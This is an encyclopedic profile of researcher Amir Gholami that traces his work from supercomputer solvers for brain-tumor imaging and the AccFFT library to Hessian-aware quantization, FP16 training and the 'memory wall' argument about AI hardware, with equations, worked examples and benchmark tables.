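# Amir Gholami: career and research from scientific computing to efficient AI

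## Doctoral work at UT Austin: parallel computing and brain tumor images

Amir Gholami is a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on making neural networks more efficient to train and run. He earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, where he wrote software for supercomputers and used it to analyze scans of brain tumors. After finishing in 2017, he joined Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher under Kurt Keutzer, and he has long worked there with Keutzer and Michael Mahoney. People outside his field know him best for the "memory wall" argument that moving data, more than arithmetic, now limits much of AI computing. Some catalogues list his early work under the surname Gholaminejad, and one bibliography, headed *Amir Gholami*, includes papers on electric power grids by another person with the same name.

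Gholami's doctoral program, in computational science, engineering and mathematics, trains people to turn physical models into programs for very large computers. His supervisor was George Biros, a professor of mechanical engineering. According to the University of Texas at Austin, Biros had by 2017 spent nearly a decade on algorithms for characterizing gliomas, the most common and aggressive type of primary brain tumor. Gholami's thesis, *Fast Algorithms for Biophysically-Constrained Inverse Problems in Medical Imaging*, is part of that work.

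### What limits a computation

A processor has to fetch numbers before it can do arithmetic on them. Engineers count the arithmetic a task needs in FLOPs (floating-point operations) and rate a machine in FLOPS, the number it can do per second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to or from its memory per second. If a program does little arithmetic on each byte it loads, the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time, and a chip with more FLOPS will not help. Such a program is memory bound. Whether a program is memory bound depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it does per byte loaded.

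Supercomputers add a second bottleneck, which is communication between their nodes. A supercomputer consists of thousands of these separate computers, each with its own memory and its own piece of the problem. When one node needs numbers from another, the data must cross a network, which is much slower than reading local memory. Communication therefore often determines whether doubling the size of the machine comes close to halving the run time.

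### The tumor as an inverse problem

A forward problem computes effects from causes, such as where a small tumor will be in a year, given how fast its cells spread. An inverse problem estimates unknown causes or parameters from observed data. Gliomas pose an inverse problem that matters for treatment, because their cells infiltrate healthy tissue well beyond what a scan shows. Doctors typically treat a margin of 1 to 4 cm around the visible tumor, based on statistics from many patients. In *An inverse problem formulation for parameter estimation of a reaction-diffusion model*, Gholami, Mang and Biros (2014) tried to estimate the invisible part of the tumor for a single patient.

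Their growth model is a reaction-diffusion equation, the standard form for something that multiplies where it is and also spreads:

∂c/∂t = ∇·(K∇c) + ρc(1 − c)

Here c is the concentration of tumor cells at each point in the brain, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term describes growth, which is exponential at rate ρ where cells are sparse and stops as c approaches 1. The term with K describes migration. Gliomas spread faster in white matter than in grey, so the model has a fivefold difference between the two. It also has a directional part, because the cells tend to follow nerve fibers. The fiber directions come from diffusion tensor imaging, an MRI technique that measures how water moves. A single number, k_f, sets how strongly the tumor follows the fibers, and nobody has a way to measure it in a living patient.

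The data are two scans of the same patient at different times. A scan shows the tumor only where c exceeds a detection threshold, and published values for that threshold range from 0.16 to 0.8 depending on the type of MRI. The optimizer then searches for the tumor's initial shape, which the model builds as a sum of Gaussian blobs, and for the value of k_f, so as to minimize

J = ½‖O₀c₀ − d₀‖² + ½‖O₁c₁ − d₁‖² + (β/2)‖p‖²

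The d's are the two scans, and the c's are the model's concentrations at the same two times. The O's mask out everything below the threshold, and p holds the heights of the blobs. The last term penalizes large values of p, which keeps the solution from fitting noise. Gholami and his co-authors held the growth rate ρ fixed.

The gradient of J is its slope, or how much J changes when each unknown changes slightly. Gradient descent, one of two broad ways to search for the minimum, takes a step downhill, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Each step takes little computation, but progress along a long narrow valley is slow because the steepest direction points mostly across it. The other way is to use a second-order method such as Newton's, which also uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply J curves in each direction. It takes short steps in directions where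 J curves sharply and long steps where J is nearly flat. However, the Hessian is large, with n² entries for n unknowns.

Gholami and colleagues avoided this problem by never forming the matrix. Each Newton step requires solving a linear system, which the conjugate gradient method can do using only products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product requires one solve of a linearized growth equation forward in time and one solve of its adjoint, a companion equation that runs backward from the final scan. They then reduced the number of products with a preconditioner, an easily computed approximation to the Hessian that replaces the varying diffusion coefficient with its average. This cut the conjugate gradient iterations from about 25 to 5. Using the same approximation to find a good starting point cut the Newton iterations from about 15 to 5. At Berkeley, Gholami used curvature again to decide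 how few bits each part of a neural network needs.

The tests used synthetic tumors on a grid of 64³ points. With a detection threshold of 0.2 and 5% noise, the reconstruction was off by 6.7% at the first scan and 4.7% at the second, and its forecast for a later time was off by 5.4%. The error in k_f was 1.3%. The results were less accurate in a two-dimensional test with several tumors, where the error in k_f was 17% at the highest threshold.

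These are good results for a solver, but they are weak evidence of medical value because the same equation was used to generate the tumors and to fit them. Real gliomas may not follow that equation. The method also needed cell concentrations, but processing a real scan usually yields only tissue classes. It required two scans from before treatment, which rarely exist for fast-growing tumors, and it ignored how a growing tumor pushes the surrounding brain aside.

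### Aligning the patient with a healthy brain

The growth equation also requires a map of the patient's brain before the tumor, but a scan from that time is rarely available. Biros's group and its collaborators therefore used an atlas, an average of several healthy people's brains, and warped it to fit the patient. Finding the warp is called image registration, and it is another inverse problem. *Distributed-Memory Large Deformation Diffeomorphic 3D Image Registration* (Mang, Gholami and Biros, 2016) describes a solver for it that runs across many nodes.

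In their formulation, one image flows along a velocity field until it matches the other, and they solve for the velocity at every grid point. They minimize the remaining mismatch plus a penalty on roughness. The penalty is needed because infinitely many warps match two images, and most are useless. The group wanted a diffeomorphism, a smooth and reversible map that never folds tissue over itself. A 256³ image, a typical clinical size, has about 50 million velocity unknowns, so its Hessian would have about 2.5 quadrillion entries. Most registration packages of the time used gradient descent, often on a much coarser warp. Mang, Gholami and Biros used Newton's method with Hessian-vector products. With their standard four time steps, each product took 32 Fourier transforms and 16 rounds of interpolation.

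Interpolation took about 60% of the total time, more than any other part. To find the image's value at a point between grid points, the program loads 64 neighboring values and does roughly ten operations on each. Each value takes eight bytes, so this is about 640 FLOPs for 512 bytes, or just over one FLOP per byte, and Mang and colleagues concluded that the step was memory bound. Gholami later made the same kind of count for language models in his work on the memory wall.

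On two nodes of Maverick, a machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a 256³ registration took 80 seconds. On 64 nodes it took 4.7 seconds, a 17-fold speedup from 32 times the hardware. The slowest step changed from interpolation, which took 28 seconds on two nodes, to communication inside the Fourier transforms, which took 1.7 seconds on 64. The solver also had a mathematical weakness that slowed it down as the group lowered the penalty on roughness. In one test on real brain images, the number of Hessian-vector products rose from 43 to 1,689, and the run took 35 times as long.

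The group then used both solvers on the full problem. In *Coupling Brain-Tumor Biophysical Models and Diffeomorphic Image Registration* (2017), Scheufele, Mang and colleagues, including Gholami, simulated tumor growth in a healthy brain, warped the result toward the patient's scan, and then corrected the growth parameters and the warp in turn until the two images agreed. A 256³ problem took a few minutes on 11 nodes. A flexible enough warp can absorb differences that the tumor model ought to explain, so good agreement between the images does not by itself show that the growth parameters are right.

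### AccFFT and the cost of moving data

Both solvers depend on the fast Fourier transform (FFT), an algorithm that rewrites a function on a grid as a sum of waves. In that form, taking a derivative is a multiplication. For N grid points, the FFT needs on the order of N log N operations, compared with N² for the direct method.

The transform is hard to run on a supercomputer because every output depends on every input. A three-dimensional transform is computed as one-dimensional transforms along each axis in turn. The simplest way to divide the grid is into slabs, but this limits a 1024³ grid to 1,024 processes. Dividing it into long, thin pencils raises the limit to about a million. Each process first transforms its pencils along one axis. For the next axis it needs complete lines of data that are spread across other processes, so all the processes in a row exchange pieces with one another,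 an operation called an all-to-all. A second exchange takes place before the transforms along the last axis.

Adding processors reduces the time spent on arithmetic faster than the time spent exchanging data. On a network like that of Titan, then a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, eight times as many processors cut the arithmetic time to an eighth but the communication time only to a quarter. Gholami, Hill and colleagues (2015) built their library, *AccFFT*, around this constraint. They used existing software for the local transforms and concentrated on the exchanges, especially those between graphics processors (GPUs). Data on a GPU normally had to be copied to the node's ordinary processor (CPU) before crossing the network, and this copy took about as long as the network exchange itself. AccFFT split the data into chunks and sent each one over the network while the next was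 being copied to the CPU.

For a 1024³ transform on Titan, increasing the CPU cores 32-fold, from 2,048 to about 65,000, gave roughly a 13-fold speedup, or 40% parallel efficiency. The GPU version scaled to 4,096 GPUs with 26% efficiency. On Maverick, the GPU version with one GPU per node was about half as fast as the CPU version with 16 cores per node. The GPU's faster arithmetic helped little because arithmetic was already a small part of the run time, and some of the CPU version's communication stayed within the node.

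AccFFT did well against other CPU libraries in the group's own benchmark. On 8,192 cores of Stampede, another Texas machine, it did a 1024³ transform in 0.024 seconds, compared with 0.040 for P3DFFT and 0.073 for PFFT, though both offered features that AccFFT lacked. *FLUPS* (2022), a paper on a later competitor, says AccFFT "is usually considered as one of the fastest" and reports that the faster of the competitor's two versions beat it by 27.7% on 128 nodes.

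SC17's 2017 speaker page, *Amir Gholami*, credits him with codes that had scaled to "200K cores". This most likely refers to a run in *FFT, FMM, or Multigrid?* (Gholami, Malhotra and colleagues, 2014), which compares five programs for solving the Poisson equation, used in fields from astrophysics to chemistry. In that run, the group's fast multipole solver (FMM), which computes nearby interactions exactly and groups distant ones together, used 229,376 cores of Titan on a problem with 600 billion unknowns. A Fourier solver also ran on that many cores, but it used P3DFFT instead of AccFFT. The figure therefore holds for software from Biros's group, but AccFFT's own scaling record is the run on 65,000 cores.

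The largest timed runs from Gholami and colleagues and from Mang and colleagues were these:

| Task and code | Machine | Problem size | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, FMM | Titan | 600 billion unknowns | 229,376 cores | 58 s |
| Poisson, P3DFFT | Titan | 8192³ | 229,376 cores | 11.3 s |
| Poisson, AccFFT | Stampede | 550 billion unknowns | 32,768 cores | 4.9 s |
| Registration | Stampede | 1024³ | 1,024 nodes | 86 s |

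The best method depended on the solution as well as on raw speed per unknown. For a solution with one very sharp internal layer, the FMM concentrated its grid points around the layer and finished in 1.8 seconds with 4.3 billion unknowns. The AccFFT run in the table solved that problem to similar accuracy but needed a fine grid everywhere.

The thesis work culminated in *A Framework for Scalable Biophysics-Based Image Analysis*, which Gholami presented in November 2017 at SC17, the main supercomputing conference. The framework combined the tumor and registration solvers, relied mainly on AccFFT and the interpolation routine, and ran on Lonestar 5 in Texas and Hazel Hen in Stuttgart. The largest registration was 4096³, with about 200 billion unknowns. According to the abstract, this was 64 times the previous state of the art, which matches the increase from the 1024³ that Mang, Gholami and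 Biros had reached a year earlier. At clinical image sizes, the speedup was about eightfold.

### Honors

That paper won the best student paper award at SC17. insideHPC's *SC17 Awards Ceremony and Conference Recap* (2017) lists it among the winners, and University of Texas at Austin's *Amir Gholami wins Best Student Paper at SC '17* (2018) confirms that it was part of his thesis. The conference typically accepts about 80 papers, of which five are nominated for the award and one wins. At SC15 in November 2015, Gholami took first place among graduate students in the ACM Student Research Competition with his work on AccFFT. The conference's recap, from SC16 (2015), records the result, as does University of Texas at Austin's *Ghattas team wins Gordon Bell Prize* (2015), which calls it the Gold Prize.

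Biographies are the only sources for the remaining honors. The SC17 biography lists him as a finalist for best student paper at SC14 in 2014 and, by 2017, for the Melosh Medal, a Duke University competition for student papers in computational mechanics. It doesn't name either paper. UXL Foundation's *Amir Gholami AI HPC 2022* (2022) says that his doctoral research on large 3D images received UT Austin's best doctoral dissertation award in 2018.

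## Early Berkeley years: curvature and low-precision networks

At Berkeley, Gholami turned from brain scans to neural networks. SC17 lists him in 2017 as a postdoc under Keutzer in the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) lab, and SC19 still lists him as a postdoc there in 2019. In 2020, SC20 lists him as a "senior research fellow" at BAIR and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). By October 2022 he was a research scientist, and UXL Foundation listed him at BAIR and RISELab, a Berkeley computer systems lab. UXL Foundation also credits him with a 2020 Amazon Machine Learning Research Award.

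Keutzer brought work on small networks designed around the hardware that runs them. In 2018 he and Gholami published SqueezeNext, an image classifier whose smallest versions include one with only 2.5 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Michael Mahoney, a Berkeley statistician with a post at ICSI, brought randomized numerical linear algebra, which estimates properties of very large matrices from random samples. Its methods suited Gholami, whose tumor solver already used a Hessian without writing out the full matrix. The three men's first joint papers, in 2018, used the Hessian to study training with large batches, where each step averages the gradient over many examples.

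### Measuring curvature without the matrix

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation works backward through the layers to compute the gradient. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights, the Hessian would have more than 600 trillion entries. Many researchers believed Hessian methods were infeasible for networks of this size.

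Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, released software that, like the tumor solver, computes only products of the Hessian with a vector. It first uses backpropagation to get the gradient g, then takes the dot product of g with a fixed vector v. The result is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the weights θ gives the product:

∂(gᵀv)/∂θ = Hv

Computing this product takes about as much work as one more backpropagation. Repeating the product and rescaling the vector each time turns the vector toward the direction of sharpest curvature. At a minimum of the loss, where no direction curves downward, the curvature in that direction is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

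One eigenvalue out of millions may not be representative, so PyHessian also estimates the trace. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Hutchinson's method estimates it from random vectors:

trace(H) = E[zᵀHz]

Each entry of z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E means the average over many draws. The product zᵀHz adds up every entry Hᵢⱼ multiplied by zᵢzⱼ. Off the diagonal, zᵢzⱼ is +1 as often as −1, so those terms average to zero. This leaves only the diagonal entries, whose sum is the trace, because zᵢ² is always 1. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3, so the average is 5, which is the trace.

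Yao and colleagues used these tools to test a common explanation of why batch normalization helps training. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network to keep their mean and spread steady, and in 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had argued that it helps by making the loss smoother. Yao and colleagues removed it from residual networks (ResNets), which have shortcuts that let information skip layers, and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a 32-layer network, the trace climbed to about 10,000, compared with 2,000 with batch normalization, as the smoothness explanation predicts. But in a 20-layer network, removing batch normalization made the loss flatter, and the largest eigenvalue was about 100 instead of 150.

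Accuracy fell in both cases, from 92.1% to 66.6% with 32 layers and from 92.0% to 87.3% with 20. The smaller network did worse even though its loss was flatter, so smoothness can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because curvature values with and without batch normalization are not quite on the same scale. Doubling the weights just before a batch normalization layer leaves the output essentially unchanged but divides the curvature for those weights by four.

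PyHessian remained in use after this dispute. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses it to plot the distribution of a network's Hessian eigenvalues. The package estimates this distribution from a small number of random starting vectors.

### Deciding how many bits each layer needs

Networks of the time usually stored each weight in 32 bits. Quantization uses fewer bits, which shrinks the model and reduces the data a chip must load. With k bits, a weight can take only 2ᵏ values. Uniform quantization spaces those values evenly over a range and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the range is −1 to 1, 4 bits give 16 values about 0.133 apart, and a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.333. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.008 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.302. The method also works on activations, the intermediate values passed from one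 layer to the next.

Some layers tolerate coarse rounding much better than others, so it makes sense to give them different precisions. However, four options for each of 50 layers give about 10³⁰ combinations. *HAWQ* (2019), short for Hessian-aware quantization, ranked layers by their largest Hessian eigenvalue and gave the sharper ones at least as many bits as the flatter ones. The researchers still had to choose the bit widths by hand.

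In *HAWQ-V2*, Dong, Yao and colleagues (2019) replaced the largest eigenvalue with the average eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by the number of weights. They illustrated the reason with two functions, 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y². The largest eigenvalue is 200 for both, but the average is 101 for the first and 199 for the second, which is much more sensitive to changes in y.

The link to rounding comes from a Taylor expansion. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small change ΔW in a layer's weights raises the loss by about ½ΔWᵀHΔW. If the rounding error has equal components along all the Hessian's eigenvectors, this equals half the average eigenvalue times the squared length of ΔW. HAWQ-V2 drops the factor of one half and adds up the layers:

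Ω = Σᵢ (trace(Hᵢ)/nᵢ) · ‖Q(Wᵢ) − Wᵢ‖²

Here nᵢ is the number of weights in layer i, Wᵢ holds the original weights and Q(Wᵢ) the rounded ones.

Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 weights each, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Layer A has an average trace of 10 and layer B has 0.1. For evenly spread weights, the average squared rounding error is the spacing squared divided by 12. The total squared error in a layer is therefore about 1.48 with 4 bits, 0.084 with 6 bits and 0.005 with 8 bits. Three ways to spend the same 12,000 bits give these results:

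| Bits for A | Bits for B | A's share of Ω | B's share of Ω | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 14.8 | 0.0005 | 14.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Giving the sensitive layer 8 bits cuts the predicted damage to less than a quarter of its level under equal precision, without increasing the model's size.

HAWQ-V2 limits its search to settings in which a sharper layer never has fewer bits than a flatter one, which leaves about 23,000 for ResNet50. It picks the setting with the lowest Ω at the desired model size, then trains the network further with the rounding in place. Scoring a thousand settings takes less than a second on one CPU. Estimating the traces of all 54 blocks of ResNet50 took 30 minutes on four GPUs. In a test on one block, 50 random vectors were enough for an accurate estimate.

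Dong and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of images for which the network's top prediction was correct, and "2+" means bit widths varied between layers, with a minimum of 2.

| Network | Method | Weight bits | Activation bits | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Original | 32 | 32 | 91.2 MB | 77.45% |
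| Inception-V3 | HAWQ | 2+ | 4+ | 7.57 MB | 75.52% |
| Inception-V3 | HAWQ-V2 | 2+ | 4+ | 7.57 MB | 75.68% |
| ResNet50 | Original | 32 | 32 | 97.8 MB | 77.39% |
| ResNet50 | HAWQ | 2+ | 4+ | 7.96 MB | 75.48% |
| ResNet50 | HAWQ-V2 | 2+ | 4+ | 7.99 MB | 75.76% |
| SqueezeNext | Original | 32 | 32 | 10.1 MB | 69.38% |
| SqueezeNext | HAWQ | 3+ | 8 | 1.09 MB | 68.02% |
| SqueezeNext | HAWQ-V2 | 3+ | 8 | 1.07 MB | 68.38% |

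The two larger networks shrank about twelvefold and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The best evidence that curvature helped comes from SqueezeNext, which reached only 65.39% accuracy at 1.12 MB when the group quantized it without Hessian information. The gain from HAWQ to HAWQ-V2 was much smaller, at most 0.36 points, and random variation between training runs might account for some of it. The main improvement was that HAWQ-V2 removed the need to choose bit widths by hand. It also beat HAQ, which used reinforcement learning to search for bit widths and reached 75.30% on ResNet50 at 9.22 MB.

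Object detectors were harder to compress. RetinaNet, a 145 MB detector, scored 35.6 on the standard precision measure for the COCO image set. Its score fell to 31.5 when the group rounded everything to 4 bits. HAWQ-V2 raised the score to 34.1 at a slightly smaller size, and to 34.4 when it also varied the number of bits used for the activations.

The theory behind Ω is less well supported than these results. Real rounding errors may not spread evenly over the eigenvectors, and adding up the layers ignores interactions between them. At 2 bits, the changes may also be too large for a second-order approximation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee the best setting.

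### Running networks on integers alone

A model can have a small file and still run slowly. HAWQ-V2 could multiply matrices in integer arithmetic but then had to convert the results back to floating point, the format computers use for numbers with fractional parts. *HAWQV3* (2020) removed that conversion by rescaling values with dyadic numbers (fractions with a power of two in the denominator), so that a chip needs only an integer multiplication and a bit shift.

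Starting from a ResNet50 with 77.72% accuracy, HAWQ-V3 reached 77.58% at 24.5 MB using 8 bits throughout. A mixture of 4 and 8 bits gave 75.39% at 18.7 MB, and 4 bits throughout gave 74.24% at 13.1 MB. HAWQ-V2's ResNet50 was less than half the size of the mixed version and slightly more accurate. HAWQ-V3 gave up this advantage so that simple integer hardware could carry out all of the network's arithmetic.

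I-BERT (2021) applied the same idea to BERT, a language model from Google. This was harder because BERT uses functions that can't be computed directly with integer addition and multiplication, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities. I-BERT replaced these functions with polynomial approximations that a chip can evaluate in integers. ZeroQ (2020) addressed HAWQ's need for training data, which a company may not be able to share.

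Researchers outside the group noticed the HAWQ series, and the survey *Mixed-Precision Neural Networks* (2022) gives HAWQ-V2 its own section. But the HAWQ results date from a period when image classifiers were the usual test. By 2025 and 2026, most work on quantization concerned language models with billions of weights, for which lengthy fine-tuning takes a lot of computation. Common methods such as GPTQ and AWQ instead quantize a trained model using a small sample of data, as do Gholami's later SqueezeLLM and KVQuant. GPTQ still uses a Hessian, but of the error in one layer's output, which is much easier to compute than the Hessian of the whole network's loss.

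### Curvature in training and in physics

HAWQ measures curvature after training, whereas a second-order optimizer uses it at every training step. Gholami and his colleagues had criticized one such optimizer, K-FAC, which approximates curvature with small matrices for each layer. Yao and colleagues cite the group's paper on K-FAC to argue that tuning its additional settings can require more resources than tuning a first-order method.

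AdaHessian, which the bibliography headed *Amir Gholami* lists at the AAAI conference in 2021, uses only the Hessian's diagonal, with one curvature value per weight. Adam, the most common optimizer of the time, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. AdaHessian divides by a running average of curvature instead, a simplified form of Newton's method. It estimates the diagonal with a variant of Hutchinson's method:

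diag(H) = E[z ⊙ Hz]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. With the small matrix from before, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give (4, 3) and (2, 1), which average to the matrix's diagonal, (3, 2). Each estimate takes a Hessian-vector product, which adds about one backpropagation to the step, although an optimizer can save time by updating the curvature only every few steps. AdaHessian did not displace Adam, and in 2025 and 2026 developers of large language models mostly used AdamW, a variant of Adam, or the newer Muon, neither of which computes a Hessian.

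A 2021 study brought Gholami back to differential equations. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, from that year's NeurIPS conference, concerns networks that learn the solution of an equation. Such a network might take a position and a time as input and return the concentration of tumor cells there. Its training loss has two parts:

L = (mismatch with known values) + λ · (violation of the equation)

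In Gholami's thesis work, a numerical solver enforced the growth equation, so the optimizer compared only solutions of that equation. A physics-informed network needs no grid or adjoint solver, but its loss includes the equation only as a penalty, so training can violate the equation to fit the data better. If the penalty's weight λ is too small, the network can fit the known values without satisfying the equation. If λ is very large, the penalty dominates the loss, which can become hard to minimize because the penalty contains derivatives of the network's output.

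The topic also suited Mahoney, who leads a machine learning group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In Berkeley Lab's *Michael Mahoney Leads Machine Learning and Analytics Group*, he says he hopes for advances in "both machine learning for science and scientific machine learning". In 2023 Gholami published another paper on training physics-informed networks and one on large pretrained models for scientific problems.

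### The claim about 16-bit training at Nvidia

According to his biographies from SC20 and the UXL Foundation, Gholami was earlier part of the Nvidia team that first made it possible to train in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format. By the same accounts, this increased computing power more than tenfold through tensor cores, the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs. His SC17 and SC19 biographies don't mention Nvidia.

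*Tensor Processing Using Low Precision Format*, a patent application by Ginsburg, Nikolaev and colleagues (2017), supports part of the claim. It describes a way to train networks in FP16, and its eight inventors include Amir Gholaminejad of Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Nvidia filed the first version on June 15, 2016, so he had contributed by then, while still a doctoral student in Texas. None of the biographies gives dates for his time at Nvidia. According to Patent Leaderboard's *Alex Fit-Florea*, the patent issued in May 2025, and Gholaminejad shares a second Nvidia patent, on rounding, from February 2021.

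The invention addresses FP16's narrow range. The format can't hold numbers above 65,504, and positive numbers much below 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, become zero. Gradients are often that small, and a network stops learning from them if they become zero. Ginsburg and colleagues store each matrix as FP16 values and one scale factor. Before multiplying two matrices, the software chooses their factors from the mean and maximum values so that the result stays in range.

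*Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), the best-known account of FP16 training, uses a different method. It keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost, adds up products in 32 bits where necessary, and multiplies the loss by a constant before backpropagation. Multiplying the loss, called loss scaling, enlarges all the gradients by the same factor, which the software divides out before updating the weights. An object detector that failed to train in FP16 without loss scaling reached 77.1% with a factor of 8, compared with 76.9% in 32 bits.

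Gholami is not among the 2017 paper's 11 authors, although Boris Ginsburg, Michael Houston and Hao Wu are named on both the paper and the patent. Nvidia's patent application for loss scaling, *Loss-scaling For Deep Neural Network Training With Reduced Precision* (Wu, Alben and Micikevicius, 2018), doesn't name him either. The record is therefore evidence that he took part in Nvidia's early FP16 work, but it doesn't connect him with the method in the 2017 paper.

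The word "first" should also be read narrowly. Narang and colleagues cite work from 2015 that trained networks on two small image sets with 16-bit fixed-point numbers and lost no accuracy. They themselves demonstrated FP16 training on large networks, across tasks from image classification to translation. The tenfold figure is also higher than theirs. They say FP16 arithmetic is two to eight times faster on recent GPUs, and they measured speedups of two to six times on individual operations limited by memory or arithmetic. NVIDIA says its support for lower-precision training began with Pascal GPUs, before Volta introduced tensor cores.

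Most developers now train large models in bfloat16 instead of FP16. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it usually doesn't need loss scaling. Some developers now use 8-bit formats for much of the arithmetic. Google Cloud advertises training in 8-bit and even 4-bit formats on its own chips, with values rounded up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average.

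## The memory wall argument and the work on running language models

Gholami's best-known paper, *AI and Memory Wall*, argues that processors have sped up so much faster than memory that moving data now limits many AI tasks, especially running language models. It began as a 2021 Medium post for RISELab, listed in the bibliography of *KVQuant* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The group's data repository, *ai and memory wall*, dates from March 15, 2021, according to ecosyste.ms' *Memory Footprint and FLOPs for SOTA Models in CV/NLP/Speech*. The full paper appeared in IEEE Micro in 2024.

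William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. They considered a processor that finds 80% of its data in its cache, a small fast memory on the chip, and fetches the other 20% from main memory (DRAM). If each fetch takes more than five cycles, fetching takes more than one cycle per operation on average. A processor that could do one operation per cycle then has to wait for data, however fast its arithmetic is.

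Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, updated this argument with 20 years of data on server hardware. They fitted a growth rate per two years to each part of the machine, and ten such periods compound to roughly the totals they report:

| | Growth per two years | Compounded over ten periods | Reported growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOPS | 3.0× | 59,049× | 60,000× |
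| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6× | 110× | 100× |
| Interconnect bandwidth (links between chips) | 1.4× | 29× | 30× |

FLOPS thus grew 600 times as much as DRAM bandwidth. But bandwidth is measured in bytes, and moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers (FP16) let the same bandwidth carry twice as many.

### Why generating text strains memory

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it generates its answer one token at a time. The chip has to load the model's weights again for each new token.

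Suppose the weights of one layer form a 4096 by 4096 matrix, with one byte per weight. The matrix takes up about 16.8 million bytes. Multiplying it by the vector for one token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 33.6 million FLOPs. The arithmetic intensity is therefore about 2 FLOPs per byte.

If the chip processes 128 tokens together, it loads each weight once and uses it 128 times. The arithmetic rises to 4.3 billion FLOPs, but the data rises only to 17.8 million bytes, counting one byte for each number that goes in or out. The intensity is then about 240 FLOPs per byte. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues put the break-even point of their Nvidia H100 at about 214 FLOPs per byte for 16-bit arithmetic. Below that point the work is memory bound, and at 2 FLOPs per byte the chip can use only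 about 1% of its peak FLOPS.

Gholami and colleagues showed the effect by running BERT and GPT-2 on an Intel server CPU. BERT reads a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. The smaller version of BERT has nearly the same dimensions as GPT-2 and needs about as many FLOPs, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length. It was even slower than the larger BERT because it moved orders of magnitude more data. The matched FLOPs make this a clear demonstration, but the models were small and the test handled one text at a time, which is the least efficient way to generate.

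Several of the paper's remedies reduce memory use but require more arithmetic. During training, a program can discard most activations and recompute them during backpropagation, which cuts memory use by up to a factor of five but adds about 20% more computation. Second-order optimizers such as AdaHessian might reduce the number of trial runs, though they use three to four times as much memory. For running models, Gholami and colleagues recommend 4-bit quantization, pruning (removing weights that matter little) and smaller models. They also suggest that chip designers give up some peak FLOPS for better caches and more memory.

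### Objections and later evidence

A company with many users can avoid much of the problem by processing their requests in batches, so that each weight it loads is used for many tokens. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their conclusion may not hold for large batches or long prompts.

Measurements on the H100 support both the argument and this exception. When Siavashi and colleagues ran four models on it, the main matrix multiplications reached 73% to 97% of the chip's peak throughput while processing new prompts, but only 6.5% to 12.7% during generation for one to eight users. Memory bandwidth was the main limit on generation, but some hardware was idle for other reasons. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and each token being generated takes one row, so a batch of eight fills only an eighth of each block. Some steps also had too few pieces of work to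 occupy all 132 processing units. With a batch of 32, waiting for memory was still the main cause of delay in one model, Qwen3-14B.

Batching helps much less with attention, the step that relates a new token to earlier ones. For every token, each layer computes a key, used to calculate the token's relevance to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. The model stores these in the KV cache and rereads them for each new token. Every user has a separate cache, so the data to be read grows in proportion to the arithmetic as the batch gets larger. In a standard 16-bit cache, each two-byte number is used in one multiplication and one addition, which gives an intensity of 1. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) share each set of keys and values, which raises the intensity to 4, still far below 214.

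Even when intensity is low, software may not use all the available bandwidth. In *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*, Dürrmeier and Lerner (2026) tested three generations of Nvidia workstation GPUs with a single user. At long contexts, attention for Qwen3-8B came close to full bandwidth on the two older GPUs but used only 21% on the newest. The newest GPU has 87% more bandwidth than the one before it, yet attention ran only about 12% faster at the longest contexts. Dürrmeier and Lerner blame software that divides the work into too few parallel pieces. They tested code generated by PyTorch's compiler, which doesn't automatically choose Flash-Decoding, an existing technique that splits the cache into more pieces. Better software could therefore make bandwidth the limit again.

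The paper's claims about training have held up less well. Gholami and colleagues used models from 2018 to 2022 to estimate that the compute needed to train large language models grew 750-fold every two years. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or 16- to 25-fold every two years. The 750-fold figure comes from a short catch-up period when developers first scaled up a new kind of model, so it is a poor guide to later growth.

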